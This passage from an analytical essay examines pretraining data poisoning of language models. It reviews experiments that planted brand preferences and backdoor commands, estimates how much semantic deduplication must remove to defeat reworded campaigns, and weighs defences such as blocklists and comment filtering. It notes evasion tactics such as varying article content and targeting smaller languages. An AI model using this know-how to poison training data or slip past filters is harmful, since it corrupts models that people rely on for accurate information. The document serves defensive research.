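Getting a comment into the corpus matters only if it changes the trained model. To test this, Graf and colleagues wrote 60 questions and answers for each of three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, always favouring the same side but giving different reasons. For each pair, they mixed 40 into the pretraining text and kept 20 for testing. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted side than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this score over models trained on clean text.

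| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Rise after pretraining | Rise after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, removed most of the effect. At the highest planted share, 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and answer, none of the shift remained in the largest model.

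That is reassuring, but it isn't a reason to rely on later training. Zhang and colleagues, whose design this experiment follows, found that planted preferences persisted through post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two studies used different post-training data, so the cause of the disagreement isn't clear. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied planted instructions that make a model run a harmful command, and concluded that developers can't assume post-training will clean up what entered the corpus. A monitor can at least block a harmful command before it runs, whereas a false belief may affect many answers without producing a single action to block.

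The experiment also provides little evidence about mass rewording, because it repeated the same 40 texts. At 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model trained on about 52 million planted tokens. If each text had about 50 tokens, the model trained on each one about 26,000 times. At 0.001%, it trained on each one about 260 times, compared with 13 for the smallest model, which may be why the larger model shifted more. Graf and colleagues added these texts to a corpus that was already deduplicated. A filter that caught exact repeats of short passages would have left only one copy of each text.

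### How many paraphrases would a filter have to remove?

A campaign that publishes its own articles is easier to detect by comparing whole documents, because each article is mostly about the planted claim. But most large pipelines compare only wording. After MinHash, the pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* generally checks candidate pairs by edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. This makes matches more accurate but doesn't make paraphrases more likely to match.

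Suppose that 10,000 reworded articles reach the corpus and a paraphrase filter has to leave fewer than 250. It must remove more than 9,750 of them, or over 97.5%. The required rate depends on how many articles arrive:

| Reworded articles that reach the corpus | Left if the filter removes 80% | Left if it removes 95% | Removal needed to leave fewer than 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 50 | Over 75% |
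| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | Over 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | Over 99.75% |

The figure of 250 documents comes from the gibberish-trigger experiments and is only an illustration. Nobody knows the threshold for beliefs, or whether a single threshold exists. If a false claim needed 2,000 documents, the filter would have to remove only a little over 80% of the 10,000.

No one has published a figure for how many planted paraphrases a real filter would remove. Armingaud and Besançon reduced their whole collection by 80%, but the rate for planted paraphrases alone could be much higher or lower. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter must catch nearly all poisoned text, because a small amount is enough to poison a model and text written as ordinary prose is hard to detect.

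Removing 97.5% isn't necessarily out of reach, since a filter doesn't have to match every pair. Suppose that any two of n planted articles have the same small chance p of scoring above the similarity cutoff, independently of all other pairs. If the pipeline merges chains of matches, the share S of the articles that end up in the main cluster satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−npS).

For S = 0.975, np has to be about 3.8. With 10,000 articles, each one needs to match only about four others on average, so p, the chance that two articles match, can be as low as 0.04%. If the filter instead compares each new article only with those it has already kept, p has to be about 2%.

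Chain merging works just as well on reports from honest reporters. The 1% error rate would merge most of claim B's 200 independent reports, and practically all of them if there were 1,000.

Real matches aren't random, either. Articles with the same structure tend to match one another and nothing else, so a pipeline would leave at least one article from every such group. A campaign can also vary the content of its articles as well as the wording. Articles that support one false claim with different details aren't paraphrases of each other, so even a perfect filter would keep them. They may also do more harm, since Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents produced deeper belief than paraphrases of a single description.

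### The cost to genuine reporting

The filter also removes text that contradicts the campaign. Suppose the 10,000 planted articles give a false date for an event and 1,000 independent reports give the true one. The table shows how the ratio of false articles to true reports depends on how many of each the filter removes.

| Planted articles removed | Genuine reports removed | Planted left | Genuine left | Planted share |
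|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10,000 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 97.5% | None | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 97.5% | 80% | 250 | 200 | 56% |
| 97.5% | 97.5% | 250 | 25 | 91% |

If the filter removes the same proportion of planted and genuine articles, the planted share doesn't change. Both dates become rarer, so the model might learn neither well, but the false date still appears ten times as often as the true one. The filter improves the balance only if it removes planted articles at a higher rate, and similarity of meaning gives it little basis for doing that. It might do so if one language model wrote all the planted articles in a similar style. But it might instead remove genuine articles faster, because reporters covering one event tend to mention the same names, places and figures.

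Planted comments are even harder to filter out, because one that calls a car more comfortable than another resembles what thousands of real drivers write. A claim-level filter would remove the real comments along with the planted ones, so the model could not learn from them how common the opinion is.

A campaign in a smaller language may need far fewer documents because there is less genuine text to outweigh them. Graf and colleagues are particularly concerned about this for models trained on languages other than English.

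### Has anyone tested it?

No published study seems to have tested semantic deduplication as a defence against pretraining poisoning. Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2024 that planted belief-changing text would get past most filters, because it is fluent English without the artifacts that filters target. They called for tests of different filtering strategies. Graf and colleagues have since tested a standard set of filters, none of which compares texts by meaning.

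The nearest test involves a different kind of system, which answers questions by looking up pictures and captions in a database. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) describes removing entries whose images have identical hashes. This greatly weakened an attack that used the same image for every planted entry about a question, because only one of those entries remained, but it had no effect on an attack that used different images. The result fits the expectation that removing exact copies of text would stop only campaigns that rely on them, but it doesn't show how well a semantic filter would work.

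To test this directly, researchers could insert invented claims into raw web pages before curation, both as whole articles and as comments, and add independent reports that contradict them. They could then run the same pages through pipelines with no deduplication, wording-based deduplication, semantic deduplication and limits based on origin. They would count how many planted and genuine texts each pipeline kept, then train models to see whether the difference changed what the models believed. The counting alone would take fairly few resources and would provide measured removal rates to replace the assumed ones in the tables above.

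### Using origin instead of wording

Several defences depend on who published a text, where it sits on the page or when it appeared. The entries below are predictions, because nobody has compared these defences in one experiment.

| Defence | Against planted comments | Against articles on a campaign's own sites | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing paraphrased documents | No | Partly | Deletes independent reports |
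| Removing repeated claims | Possibly | Possibly | Also deletes genuine agreement |
| Blocking or limiting sources | No | Yes, if developers can identify the sites | Loses other text from those sites |
| Handling comments separately | Yes | No | Loses useful discussion |
| Comparing crawls | Partly | No | Flags ordinary new comments |
| Flagging sudden clusters | Only with passage-level comparison | Yes | Also flags breaking news |

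*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked known sources from its training data. They excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language data by topic. They believed they were the first to filter state propaganda this way in language model training. A blocklist keeps out every reworded version of an article on the blocked sites and leaves independent reports in. But it covers only sites that investigators have already attributed to a campaign, and it doesn't catch copies on other sites.

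Developers can also identify many sources in an existing corpus. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes 118 million state media articles extracted from the FineWeb corpora by matching web domains. All of these articles had remained after deduplication and filtering. State media isn't necessarily false, and much of it is routine news, so labelling it or giving it less weight may make more sense than deleting it.

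Developers can limit how much each source contributes without judging whether the source is honest. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the Pravda network has more than 190 websites. A limit of 100 articles per site would leave about 19,000 of the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024. If developers knew that the sites belonged together, they could apply the limit to the whole network and leave only 100. But the same limit would remove nearly all the articles from a newspaper that had published 100,000 on different subjects. Counting each source at most once per claim would avoid that, but it requires matching claims, which semantic filters still do poorly.

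None of these limits would do much about comments, which appear on thousands of sites with different owners. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately. This would be easy to try, because the extraction program they used, Resiliparse, has a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content and another that skips chosen parts of a page, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation. But removing comments would also remove discussions that help a model, such as corrections under an article or answers to a technical question. A developer could keep comments from sites that require an account and drop the rest.

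Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post, or moderating repetitive comments. WordPress appears on 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so safer default settings in WordPress could reduce the problem more than a change to any one training pipeline.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing successive crawls of a page and treating new user-submitted text as higher risk. For example, a page that had the same ten comments for six years and then gains one about vaccines is worth checking. But most new comments are harmless, and the check requires an earlier crawl. It would also have to run before any deduplication step that keeps only the latest version of the page.

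A sudden surge of documents making the same claim could be a useful warning even when it isn't good grounds for deleting them. If a pipeline stored crawl dates and domains along with cluster sizes like those *FineWeb2* recorded, it could flag clusters that grew unusually fast. Those records would cover only near-copies, so finding reworded campaigns would require semantic matching.

Paraphrase detection may be more useful for flagging clusters of similar articles for human review than for removing them automatically. A false match would then take up some of a reviewer's time instead of removing an independent report from the corpus. An earthquake also produces thousands of similar articles in a day, but they come from established outlets with separate owners. Reviewers could count a cluster as a single source if most of its articles come from new or linked sites, and leave it unchanged if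 they come from independent newsrooms. Telling these cases apart reliably would require better ownership records than most corpora have.

Even a perfectly clean corpus wouldn't protect a chatbot that looks up answers on the web. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. GDI, a group that studies disinformation, suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites attributed to malicious state actors in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Such a list could be used for both search and training.
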